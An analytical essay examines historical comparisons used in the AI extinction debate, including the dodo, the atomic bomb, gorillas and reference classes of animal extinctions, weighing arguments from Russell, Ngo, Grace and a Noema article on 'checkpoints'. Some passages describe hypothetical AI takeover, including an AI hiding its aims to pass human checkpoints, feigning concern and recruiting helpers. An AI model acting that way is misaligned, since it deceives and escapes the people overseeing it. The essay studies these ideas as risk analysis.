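# Extinction and nuclear comparisons in the debate over AI risk: what they imply and how people respond

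## What a historical comparison claims, and what it can show

People who argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity often reason from history. Their dispute reached a wide public in May 2023, when scientists and technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed a one-sentence statement. They wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (MPR News, *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, 2023).

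Some speakers explain the risk from advanced AI by comparing it to the extinction of the dodo. The sailors who landed on Mauritius had no hostility toward the bird, but it was extinct less than a century later. These speakers argue that people may also die out if they build machines that outclass them as the sailors outclassed the dodo. Other speakers compare AI to the atomic bomb. Physicists needed only a few years to make a weapon that could destroy a city, and governments came to see it as unlike any other weapon. These speakers argue that governments should take advanced AI at least as seriously.

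These speakers fear an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction means that no living human remains, so even a catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the collapse of civilisation does not imply it either. Surveys tend to combine extinction with other permanent losses. Respondents to the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put it above 10%, but their answers do not show how many had literal extinction in mind.

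The dodo speaker also assumes a misaligned superintelligence. The usual definition of superintelligence, a hypothetical form of AI, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) quotes: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An AI is misaligned if its goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that people are racing to build entities that are smarter than humans and pursue their own goals, with no reliable method for keeping those goals compatible with human ones.

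### The comparison as an argument

An analogy is an argument or explanation that carries a conclusion from a known case to a less known one because the two are alike in relevant ways. The known case is the source (the dodo, the bomb) and the case under discussion is the target (advanced AI). In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. In the dodo comparison, the relation between the stronger and weaker parties has to match, but people need not look like birds, nor computers like a ship's crew. Humans are the stronger party in the source, as the sailors, and the weaker party in the target, in the place of the birds.

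A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another and, unlike an analogy, need not carry any conclusion. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, gives the example that people talk about attacking a position or defending an argument because they think of arguing as war. They don't conclude from this that debates are physically violent. Calling an AI an alien or a demon works in the same way until somebody draws a conclusion from it, at which point it becomes an analogy and has to be judged as one.

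What would that take? In its simplest form, an analogical argument observes that the source resembles the target in some respects, notes that the source has a further feature, and infers that the target has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows how much nonsense this lets through. Among swans, having the same colour obeys the same logical rules as being congruent does among line segments, yet it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to come in groups because swans of one colour do. The resemblance is real and has nothing to do with flocking. For this reason the philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link in the source and no essential difference in the target, and Paul Bartha later asked for a clear connection between the known similarities and the projected one, with no critical disanalogy. Their requirements yield a scheme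 with four premises:

1. The source had features A, and it had outcome O.
2. In the source, features A produced outcome O.
3. The target has features A, or will have them.
4. No relevant difference between source and target defeats the inference.

If all four hold, there is reason to expect O in the target. A difference is relevant if it affects the feature on which the conclusion depends, and most arguments about AI comparisons are about whether some difference is relevant.

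Testing a drug on rats to predict its effect on people follows this pattern. Suppose a compound relieves pain in rats, and pharmacologists establish that it works by binding to certain receptors in the nervous system, for instance because the effect disappears when they block those receptors. People have the same kind of receptors, so the compound should relieve their pain too. It doesn't matter that rats also have fur and tails. But if the human liver broke the compound down before it reached the brain, that one difference would make the prediction fail, however many other similarities remained.

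In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, one of a set of synthetic compounds he was testing, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it shared morphine's narcotic effects too. The analogy gave him a hypothesis, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed it. Similarly, in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew of no causal connection between these properties and attraction to pointed metal, but he still predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his success to argue that Hesse's causal requirement is too strict.

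That may be right when a test can follow, but nobody can run an experiment to see whether AI would cause human extinction. Researchers can check some premises on existing systems, such as whether an AI ever pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The argument therefore has to rely on its causal premise more than Franklin's did, because he could test his conclusion by experiment.

Adding similarities does not necessarily strengthen a comparison. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some scientists take as a hint that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But the added similarity is cold, which makes life less likely, so the argument for life is weaker for present-day Mars despite the closer match. A long list of ways in which AI is like or unlike the bomb is just as suspect until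 someone explains how each item affects the outcome.

The science writer Michael Shermer calls the analogy between human nature and computer nature false because humans have emotions and computers do not. Whether this difference matters depends on what caused the harm in the historical case. If conquerors destroy because they hate or covet, a machine without feelings lacks the relevant feature. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) gives the counterexample of an AI programmed to maximise paperclip production, which wipes out humanity because it calculates that this is an efficient way to make more. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) points out that farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, with no wish to enslave the species, and that road builders flatten an anthill without a thought. On this account, the harm comes from superior capability and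 indifference, and a machine without emotions can have both.

I think this refutes Shermer's objection as stated, but it leaves open whether real AI systems will have the features in question. The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that they will. In Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, he says that a highly intelligent entity is unlikely to pursue any one goal single-mindedly, and that intelligence and agency evolved together in humans but may be separate in machines. He distrusts claims of the form "AI is like X" but accepts the narrower "this aspect of AI is like X". The scheme applies only to the narrower claim, because that claim names the features.

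### Four uses

A speaker may use a historical comparison to show that an outcome is possible, to estimate how likely it is, to suggest a policy, or to gain attention. Because these purposes have different requirements, a comparison that serves one can fail at another.

The claim that something is possible is the easiest to support, and a single case is often enough. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the eighteenth-century debate over whether species could go extinct at all. The anatomist Georges Cuvier ended that debate with mammoth fossils, since one extinct species was enough to settle it. The dodo likewise shows that a more capable newcomer can wipe out a species without meaning to. Extending that conclusion to people still takes the full argument from analogy, because people can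 foresee a threat and organise against it, and that might be the difference that matters.

Estimating how likely an outcome is requires a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate how often it occurs. A single case doesn't give a rate, so the speaker has to say which cases belong in the set, and the estimate depends heavily on that choice. Flightless birds that met sailors on small islands suggest a high risk of extinction, but a set of animals that live close to people would include rats and pigeons, which have thrived. A columnist for The American Conservative, in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (September 2026), uses the extinction warnings he has lived through, from Soviet missiles to nuclear winter to climate change. Since none came true, he starts out sceptical about AI, though he admits that his scepticism is weakening. His sample is flawed because nobody would be left to record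 a warning that proved correct, so it could never include one.

Philosophers also commonly distinguish possibility from likelihood. An analogy may show that an idea deserves investigation, or it may make the idea probable to some degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping these apart because it is hard to translate one into the other. In many disputes over the dodo comparison, one side seems to mean only that something could happen, while the other hears a claim about how likely it is.

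To suggest a policy, a comparison must also show that some measure worked, or would have worked, in the historical case, and that the conditions it depends on also hold for AI. Speakers often skip this. People who invoke the dodo usually want AI developers to slow down. Singularity Weblog's *Humanity is Dead as the Dodo* uses it to urge the opposite. It argues that the dodo perished because it did not adapt, so people should embrace technology and become "transhuman", and that those who refuse to change will eventually go extinct. The dodo's extinction is consistent with both readings. Choosing between them requires knowing what could have saved the dodo and whether people have an equivalent.

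Attention depends on how audiences respond, so researchers measure it with surveys and experiments, not by examining a comparison's premises. Even *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema article that calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, concedes that discussing it draws the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety. It also raises the concern that using such an emotive issue may backfire.

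Few images grip an audience as strongly as the atomic bomb, but it is a poor precedent for extinction because it has not caused one. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Michael Vermeer, 2025) argues that even an all-out nuclear war would probably not kill every human. The comparison can still support a claim about catastrophe on a vast scale. It can also illustrate something other than destruction. Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will* uses the race for the bomb to explain a "fast takeoff", a leap in an AI's abilities so sudden that the world has no time to prepare.

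### Fifty-five analogies for AI

The dodo and the bomb compete with a crowd of other comparisons. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review from 2023, and sorted them into five themes:

- essence, or what AI is (a black box, a brain, an alien);
- operation, or how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher);
- relation, or how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave);
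- function, or how people use it (a judge, a weapon, a substitute for labour);
- impact, or its unintended risks and side effects (a pollutant, a driver of existential risk).

Maas classifies the nuclear comparison under function. He lists nuclear weapons as an example of AI as a "critical strategic asset", a frame that directs policymakers to geopolitics, development races between states and global proliferation. Weapons of mass destruction appear under the same theme as a kind of "weapon". Existential risk is a separate entry, under impact, and Maas ties it to questions of aligning AI's values and whether to pause its development. So in his atlas the nuclear comparison concerns rivalry among governments, while many who use it in the extinction debate want to convey the size of the danger.

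No entry in Maas's collection compares humans to a displaced animal. The "animal" entry compares AI to a creature with some autonomy and less than human competence, which might deserve protection from abuse. The closest entry to the dodo comparison is "next evolutionary stage or successor", listed under relation, which Maas links to "macro-historical implications" and to transhumanist ethics. The dodo comparison is probably missing because he gathered descriptions of what AI is like, and it mainly describes what people would be like beside AI.

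Maas argues that such comparisons matter at five stages from invention to law. They shape innovation, and some scholars credit the phrase "computer on wheels" with keeping engineers committed to electric cars during a downturn. They influence which academics study a technology and what tools they use. They help set the agenda, as when campaigners gained ground against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines by emphasizing visceral injuries, though the same approach was less effective against "killer robots". During policymaking, officials who think of AI as a "product" turn to product-safety law, which can miss risks that arise while a system is still in development. In court, artists suing the makers of image generators call the software a collage tool, while others liken it to an art inspector who only takes measurements. The choice of comparison could decide whether training such a system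 infringes copyright.

Much of this evidence consists of cases in which a term and a policy occurred together. The US military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain like land or sea, and later created US Cyber Command. It might have created the command even if it had used a different term. Maas himself cites an experiment on metaphors for crime in which the wording shifted people's preferences but didn't change which option most people preferred.

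His warnings about unreflective use are easier to accept, since they depend less on claims about cause and effect. Settling on one analogy hides the alternatives. An analogy may miss a key trait of the technology or suggest one it lacks, and it can keep people from understanding the technology on its own terms. He wants policymakers to ask which features a metaphor emphasizes, which it hides, what else they could have chosen, and what each choice implies for regulation.

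Maas also holds that a metaphor cannot in a sense be "wrong", only more tenuous or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable for metaphors, but an analogy offered as an argument can be wrong. The dodo comparison is wrong if the sailors' arrival did not cause the extinction, or if an advanced AI will not share the features responsible. Maas's examples from law show that a poor fit has consequences. The Outer Space Treaty barred nuclear weapons from orbit, and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could place them in space without, strictly speaking, putting them "in orbit".

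## The dodo: extinction without hostility

The dodo was a flightless pigeon that lived only on Mauritius, a small island in the Indian Ocean. It stood about a metre tall and weighed between 10.6 and 21.1 kilograms, according to Oxford University Museum of Natural History's *The Oxford Dodo*. Arab traders knew of the island by the thirteenth century and the Portuguese by the early sixteenth, but neither seems to have tried to settle there. In September 1598 a Dutch fleet came across Mauritius by chance and claimed it for the Netherlands. *A synopsis of the pre-human avifauna of the Mascarene Islands* (Hume 2013) begins the island group's documented history with this event. The Dutch East India Company kept a settlement on Mauritius from 1638 to 1658 and again from 1664 to 1710.

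### The last sightings

The review *The Dodo and the Red Hen* counts nineteen accounts from the forty years before the first settlement that definitely mention dodos. It counts one from the twenty years of that settlement, about a bird that the Dutch shipped to Japan in 1647. In 1662 survivors of a shipwreck reported no dodos on the main island, but one of them, Volkert Evertsz, found some on the Ile d'Ambre, an islet off the coast. His party herded the birds together and caught them by hand. When the men held one by the leg, it cried out, the others ran to help it, and the men caught them too. Specialists commonly treat this as the last confirmed sighting.

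Later records are hard to interpret because the settlers who came in 1664 gave the dodo's name to another bird. Three of them described a "dodo" or "dodaers" that was red and the size of a hen, which was the red hen, a flightless rail. In 1674 the governor, Hubert Hugo, recorded the testimony of Simon, an escaped slave who had lived on the island for years and claimed to have seen a real dodo twice. Hugo added that no Dutch resident could truthfully say the same. An English sailor, Benjamin Harry, mentioned dodos in 1681 without describing them, and another governor's hunting records list as many as 50 "dodaarsen" between 1685 and 1688, also without a description.

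David Roberts and Andrew Solow tried to get round the problem with statistics in 2003. A rare species can live on for years after anybody last sees it, so the date of the last sighting may be a poor estimate of the date of extinction. They took the ten most recent confirmed sightings (1598, 1601, 1602, 1607, 1611, two in 1628, 1631, 1638 and 1662) and used a general result about such records: whatever pattern the full series follows, its last few dates have roughly the same kind of joint distribution, which statisticians call the Weibull form. Their estimate of the extinction year is a weighted sum of the ten dates. The weights add up to one but some are negative, so the sum can fall later than 1662. They depend on a shape parameter, ν, which comes from the spacing of the sightings:

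ν = [1 / (k − 1)] × Σ log[(T₁ − Tₖ) / (T₁ − Tᵢ₊₁)], summed from i = 1 to i = k − 2

Here k is the number of sightings, T₁ is the latest date and Tₖ the earliest. For the dodo, ν is 0.39 and the estimated year of extinction is 1690. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1669 to 1797, because sightings had become so rare by the end. Counting Simon's claim as a sighting in 1674 moves the estimate only to 1700.

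A weakness of the method is that it counts only sightings, so a decade in which residents lived on Mauritius and saw no dodo has no effect on the result. Cheke (2014), in *Speculation, statistics, facts and the Dodo's extinction date*, gives that decade a good deal of weight and concludes that the bird died out on the main island in the 1640s and on its offshore refuge in 1662. Hume told Live Science's *Dodo Tales* that he thinks it lasted until about 1690, and he finds it presumptuous to say what Harry did or did not see. On either account, the dodo died out less than a century after the first Dutch landing.

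### What killed the dodo

Cheke grants that a few decades matter little in themselves, but the date of the extinction is relevant to its cause. In *Island extinctions*, Wood, Alcover and colleagues (2017) attribute most losses on islands to people, who hunted, destroyed habitat and introduced predators. For the dodo, the evidence is indirect, and nobody can say how much each of these causes contributed.

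Hunting certainly played a part. Dodos had no fear of people, and Evertsz's party could take as many as it managed to surround. But by some accounts the red hen was also easy to kill. One settler in the 1660s wrote that anybody who waved a cap could draw a whole group within reach of a stick. A German visitor still saw big flocks in the 1670s, though the bird was rare by 1691. If clubbing tame birds was enough to finish off the dodo within a generation, the red hen's survival in flocks needs explaining. Its speed may be part of the answer, since an Englishman who visited in 1668 found that red hens ran too fast around the trees for a man to catch.

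Introduced animals were probably at least as important a cause. François Cauche, a French traveller, reported that the dodo laid a single egg in a grass nest on the ground, so a pig or monkey that found the nest would have destroyed the pair's whole clutch. Evertsz also found goats on the islet where the last known dodos lived, and cuts in some of their ears suggested that the Dutch had left them there, but goats do not eat eggs. Lost forest looks like the weakest of the three causes if Cheke is right about the 1640s, because the Company had held the island for less than a decade by then. Most of the destruction of the islands' ecosystems came over the following two centuries.

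The sailors killed dodos for food, but nobody meant to wipe out the species. Much of the damage probably came from animals that nobody was directing.

### How the bird became an emblem

The dodo's extinction made so little impression that people later doubted the bird had existed. National Geographic's *The Dodo is Dead, Long Live the Dodo* summarises a 2008 paper in which Samuel Turvey and Anthony Cheke documented that many French naturalists thought the dodo was a fantasy. The Biologist's *Dodo detectives* quotes the naturalist Hugh Strickland, who wrote in 1848 that many people had come to associate the dodo with the griffin and the phoenix. Strickland had to work from the remnants of one specimen in Oxford and a foot in London.

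In 1865, a railway engineer on Mauritius noticed labourers piling up bones as they dug peat from a marsh. He told George Clark, a schoolteacher who had been searching for dodo remains for twenty years, and Clark sent bones to the anatomist Richard Owen, who described them. *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, with a dodo drawn by John Tenniel, appeared the same year. Turvey and Cheke called the bird's rise to fame "fortuitous" in their title. Cheke, citing their work, describes the dodo as the first animal known from life, rather than only from fossils, that people recognised as extinct.

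The dodo's fame has little to do with how typical its extinction was. Mauritius alone lost many other species that few people could name. The dodo still shows that such an extinction can happen, but it is weak evidence of what usually happens when a more capable species arrives.

### The argument from the dodo, the rhinoceros and the ant hill

Writers on AI use other animals to make a similar point. One of them, answering sceptics, imagines asking rhinos how well humans are aligned with rhino interests. The rhinos would give a poor rating, although people bear them no particular malice. People wanted their horns as medicine or to increase virility, and poachers meeting that demand drove them close to extinction. The American Conservative also uses the example of builders who flatten an ant hill without a thought, in this case to put up a skyscraper.

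Sailors and poachers wanted something from the animal's body, while the builders want only the ground under the ants. An AI would presumably have little use for human bodies, so the ant hill is closer to what writers on AI usually fear. But the crew destroys only one colony, and ants remain extremely common. To exterminate a species, a building site would have to cover everywhere the species lives. The dodo is a better comparison on this point, because its whole range was one island.

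Put together in the form of an analogical argument, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The people who came to Mauritius were far more capable than the dodo, and they pursued projects of their own that changed the conditions it lived in.
2. Those projects caused its extinction, without anybody wishing for it.
3. Advanced AI may become far more capable than people and pursue projects that change the conditions people live in.
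4. No relevant difference between the two cases defeats the inference.

From this it should follow that people could die out even if no AI bears them any ill will.

The first two premises are well supported. Specialists disagree about the date and the mix of causes, but no serious account of the extinction depends on sailors hating the birds. It is harder to say whose projects caused the extinction. *Dead as a Dodo* (2023) attributes it to Western European imperialism, which places responsibility much more on a system of trade and conquest than on the sailors who killed the birds. Applied to AI, that reading would be a warning about companies and governments that race one another and accept side effects none of them wants, as much as about the machines.

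The historical record also supports less than speakers sometimes infer. It shows that extinction doesn't require hostility, but not that superior capability is enough to cause it. Whether intelligence in particular explains human dominance is a separate dispute. Most of the argument therefore depends on the third and fourth premises, and critics can point to at least four differences.

Dodos did not make humans and had no influence over what Dutch sailors wanted, whereas people choose how to train an AI, can test it before they release it and, at present, can switch it off. This is the most important disanalogy, and it is relevant because it affects whether an AI will have harmful projects in the first place. But it defeats the inference from the dodo's fate to ours only if developers succeed in giving the AI the goals they intended. People who press the comparison usually think developers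 will fail, so the disagreement becomes one about misalignment, and the dodo case has no bearing on that.

Island species had no defences. Evertsz described birds running toward a captured companion and being caught themselves, behaviour that would have been fatal anywhere with large predators. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* notes that Africa, where large animals evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer of them than other continents did, and takes this as a hopeful sign that people can adapt to AI as it develops. African animals had a very long time to adapt, whereas an AI that improved within years would leave people little time. On the other hand, people can foresee danger, so they don't have to wait for evolution.

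Some species did well as humans spread. Rats travelled the world on the same ships that ruined Mauritius, dogs formed a partnership with humans, and cattle became numerous because people found them useful. Humans would likewise avoid extinction if an AI needed them, or if they proved hard to get rid of. But few people would accept the position of cattle as a good outcome, and existential risk includes living like a well-fed herd under somebody else's control. The example of cattle is therefore a good objection to the claim that AI would cause extinction, but it does little to answer the wider claim that AI poses an existential risk.

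People sometimes protect species. Conservationists rescued the Mauritius kestrel, which lives on the island where the dodo died out, after its known wild population had fallen to four birds in the 1970s. The southern white rhinoceros recovered from perhaps a hundred animals or fewer to well over ten thousand. In both cases a more capable species changed its behaviour because some of its members cared. These recoveries are encouraging only if the AI would care about humans, so the argument again depends on its goals. They also suggest that protection tends to come late, when few animals remain.

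### Counting extinctions

A speaker who wants a rate from this record, and not only a possibility, has several reference classes to choose from.

The broadest comparison group with decent records is all mammal species since 1500. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species, counts a little over 80 extinctions in that time among about 6,000 species, or between 1% and 2%. Someone who treats humanity as one mammal species among many, living alongside something more capable, would start from a low figure like this.

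Losses were heavier among large animals that met people for the first time. A 2004 review by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues counted the genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms that disappeared near the end of the last ice age. Australia lost 88% of these genera, South America 83% and North America 72%, compared with 18% in Africa. Because a genus disappears only when all its species do, the loss of species was greater still. The essay on palaeontology and AI argues that people caused most of this, since animals in the Americas had survived many similar climate shifts without major losses. Researchers still disagree about how much the climate contributed.

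Island animals fall in between. *Legacy of the dodo*, an article on conservation in Mauritius, reports that the island lost 11 of its 21 endemic bird species (those found nowhere else) and two of its three fruit bat species. The bird figure may well be too low, since Hume warns that the fossil record is far from complete and that the original bird life must have been more diverse than researchers have so far described.

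| Reference class | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Mammal species worldwide since 1500 | 1–2% |
| Large-mammal genera, Africa | 18% |
| Endemic birds of Mauritius, in *Legacy of the dodo* | 52% |
| Large-mammal genera, North America | 72% |
| Large-mammal genera, South America | 83% |
| Large-mammal genera, Australia | 88% |

The implied risk rises about fiftyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, though every row describes what happened to animals after people began to affect their lives. Part of the gap is an artefact of the dates chosen. A count that starts in 1500 leaves out the species that people had already exterminated, so it mostly covers species that were hardier or lived out of people's reach.

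Humans do not match any single row of the table. Like the giant marsupials of Australia, they are large mammals that breed slowly, usually one child at a time, and have never met anything more capable than themselves. But they also number more than eight billion, live on every continent and eat almost anything, which makes them more like rats. Nothing in the historical record combines those features, so choosing one row means deciding in advance which features matter.

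A more serious problem is that each row covers many victims but only one newcomer, *Homo sapiens*. The table can show how one powerful species treated many weaker ones. For the question of how a new kind of agent would treat humans, the relevant sample size is the number of newcomers, which is one, or a handful if other animals qualify. The 88% figure for Australia is therefore not the probability that AI would exterminate people, just as one burglar's record does not measure how often strangers steal.

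Nearly all the mammal species of 1500 still exist, yet in 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that wild mammals make up only about 4% of the total mass of mammals on Earth, compared with about 60% for livestock and about 36% for humans. For anyone worried about AI, the 4% figure may be more instructive than any extinction rate, because the most common outcome for a wild mammal species under human dominance has been to survive in reduced numbers, on land that people have left to it.

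### Would people see it coming?

The strongest published challenge to these comparisons comes from four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in the Noema article that called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They first object to the idea that more intelligent species naturally exterminate less intelligent ones. They point out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and helped cause the mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This is a fair objection to the view that intelligence is what causes extinction. It doesn't refute the careful form of the dodo argument, which requires only that one party change the conditions another depends on, and plants are, if anything, a clearer example of extinction without hostility than sailors are.

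Their main argument concerns mechanisms. When one species causes the extinction of another, they write, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the climate or the other species' niche. They hold that none of these fits AI as it stands:

- AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and networks. It would have a reason to dispense with them only after the automation of mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centre construction.
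- AI cannot hunt people physically. It could kill great numbers if it had autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction, but governments would have to build such systems first.
- AI's effect on the climate depends on how much infrastructure people choose to build for it and how they power it.

They call each of these conditions a checkpoint, a visible change that would have to occur before extinction became a realistic threat, so people could notice it and step in. They add that robotics lags well behind software, so full automation would take a long time. In their view, a superintelligence would also recognise that it needed humans much as humans need oxygen-producing plants, and mutual benefit is far more likely than competition. They therefore oppose making the risk of extinction by AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they support some research on it.

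They also consider the reply that an AI might manipulate people into building the power stations or deploying the weapons. They propose investing in defences against existing manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot phishing.

The writer who used the rhinoceros replied to the article, conceding that AI is a long way from maintaining itself but thinks this may change, whether in 15 years or 150. Countries have reasons to give AI more authority over infrastructure, because it could bring them an economic or military advantage over rivals. An AI that can deceive might also hide its aims while passing the checkpoints. It could feign concern for people, recruit human helpers by promising medical advances and carry out a plan over years. The writer also disputes the comparison that Richards and colleagues draw with Pascal's wager, in which the badness of hell is meant to outweigh its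 improbability. That comparison works only if extinction by AI is improbable, and the writer thinks they haven't shown this.

Both sides seem partly right. Factories, mines and data centres are hard to hide, and people, unlike dodos, can notice them and draw conclusions. Richards and colleagues are also right that an AI that depends on human labour has a reason to keep some humans alive. Critics who assume an AI so capable that no checkpoint could ever catch it are assuming most of what they need to prove.

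Yet a checkpoint helps only if somebody is willing to stop there. No single decision would turn a partly automated economy into a fully automated one, and each step would be profitable for whoever took it. The analogy with plants is also only partly reassuring. People depend on plants completely, but they have still cleared forests and exterminated plant species, because they need oxygen and food from some plants, not the survival of every species. Similarly, an AI that needed workers would have a reason to keep workers, but not necessarily anyone else.

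The dependence argument also doesn't cover an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. An article in The American Conservative describes a system ordered to stop people from making war, which seizes doomsday weapons and kills everyone. If ending war is its only goal, it has no reason to care that the power stations will fail a few weeks later. The article also mentions the theory that capable systems would value their own survival as a means to almost any goal. Richards and colleagues' argument would hold for such a system for as long as it needed human help, which would depend on how quickly machines could take over the physical work.

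## Gorillas, Neanderthals and conquered peoples: does greater ability bring control?

The idea that machines would spare people because they need them is much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became known for the novel *Erewhon*. In the letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler argues that people are creating their own successors, since each improvement gives machines more power to regulate themselves. Once the machines are supreme, he writes, man will be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man".

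Butler thought this might be pleasant. People on the whole treat their horses and dogs kindly, and machines would need humans to build, feed and repair them. Richards and colleagues make much the same argument about chip factories and power stations. But Butler also noticed that people were already using machinery to make machinery, and he thought nothing would please people more than to see machines reproduce. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed. The letter is partly a joke, so it is hard to tell whether he meant the reassurance or the call for destruction.

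The later history of the horse suggests that he was right to worry about how long the need would last. Americans kept more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers stopped breeding them because tractors and lorries did the same work for less money, not because they had turned against the animals.

### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the modern version of Butler's worry the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he defines it as the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes this definition alongside similar remarks by other writers. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas unknowingly gave rise to the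 line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on whether people clear a forest or enforce a hunting ban. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees and other species survive "only because we deign to allow it".

The gorilla problem differs from the dodo argument because gorillas still exist. It concerns who decides, and it would remain even if people had never killed a gorilla. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) presents it as a conundrum: intelligence gives people power over other species, and people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they must find a way to keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Russell quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that people should expect machines to take control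 at some stage. Russell treats this as a problem that engineers can solve by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. He also considers a ban on general-purpose, human-level AI. The Next Web quotes his objection that ending AI research would remove one of the main ways to understand human intelligence.

The researcher Richard Ngo coined a broader name. The second species argument holds that humans control other species through greater intelligence, so a more intelligent AI could come to control humans. In Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the explanation is that human intelligence allows people to coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better at those tasks and do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species"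 on Earth. Ngo divides the argument into four claims:

- people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans;
- those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals;
- the goals will conflict with human ones;
- the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident that people will build superhuman AIs, then that misaligned agents would take control, then that their goals would conflict with ours. He is least sure that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals. He judges each claim assuming that the earlier claims in his argument are true. The gorillas' history provides no evidence on the claim he doubts most, because the newcomers in that case, humans, already had goals.

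The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a much shorter version, in which AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and "that's scary". He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a simple picture that helps people grasp an idea. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* spells out more of the steps. Its version ends with the conclusion that AI will dominate humans, which is not yet a catastrophe, because a dominant party could be benevolent. To reach a conclusion about existential risk, the argument needs a premise about goals as well:

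1. Humans control other species because they are better at thinking and at coordinating.
2. AI could come to exceed humans at both.
3. The stronger party would then control the weaker, whose fate would depend on the stronger party's goals.

### Brains or culture

If intelligence brought control in general, cleverer animals should dominate less clever ones. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. A defender can answer that humans crossed a threshold that no elephant came near. Many critics identify this threshold with culture, the ability to store knowledge in language and artefacts and add to it over generations.

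Prehistory gives some support to the view that control depends on accumulated knowledge as well as individual ability. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but people began to farm only about 12,000 years ago. For most of the time before that, they had brains much like ours but little control over the world around them. A modern person of average ability can do things that no Stone Age genius could, mainly because other people have already worked out how.

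In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace argues that people who imagine an AI somewhat smarter than a human inventing better weapons than a whole society are off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Her example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She also points out that most of what a person can do comes from the technology that society shares. Somebody twice as clever as everybody else would get a larger share of that technology, not technology that is twice as good.

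Defenders of the second species argument have a good answer to part of this objection, because culture depends on cognition. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn human language, though they had the same teachers as the children. *Limits to Learning*, an essay sceptical that AGI would quickly become dominant, describes how human genes adapted to culture over a very long time, for instance by reducing muscle strength once people used tools for heavy work. Culture and intelligence developed together, so one can explain human power without ruling out the other.

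AI may also be better suited to culture than people are, because it can absorb a large share of everything people have written and developers can copy it. Ngo expects the transition to superintelligence to depend on interactions among many AGIs, including cultural learning from one another. Grace concedes that a superhuman AI would probably be superhumanly good at taking in information and coordinating, and that the cultural account therefore doesn't make AI systems any less likely to outperform humans.

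She finds a more promising difference in access. People gain power from society through jobs, property, legal rights and the trust of others, and society may not grant these to AI. If an AI system's work earns money, the money goes to its owner. Some knowledge may also be available only to those who live among people. This difference is relevant because gorillas never had a say in whether humans could own land. But it will protect people only while they restrict that access, and a company may profit by giving its AI control over purchasing or hiring.

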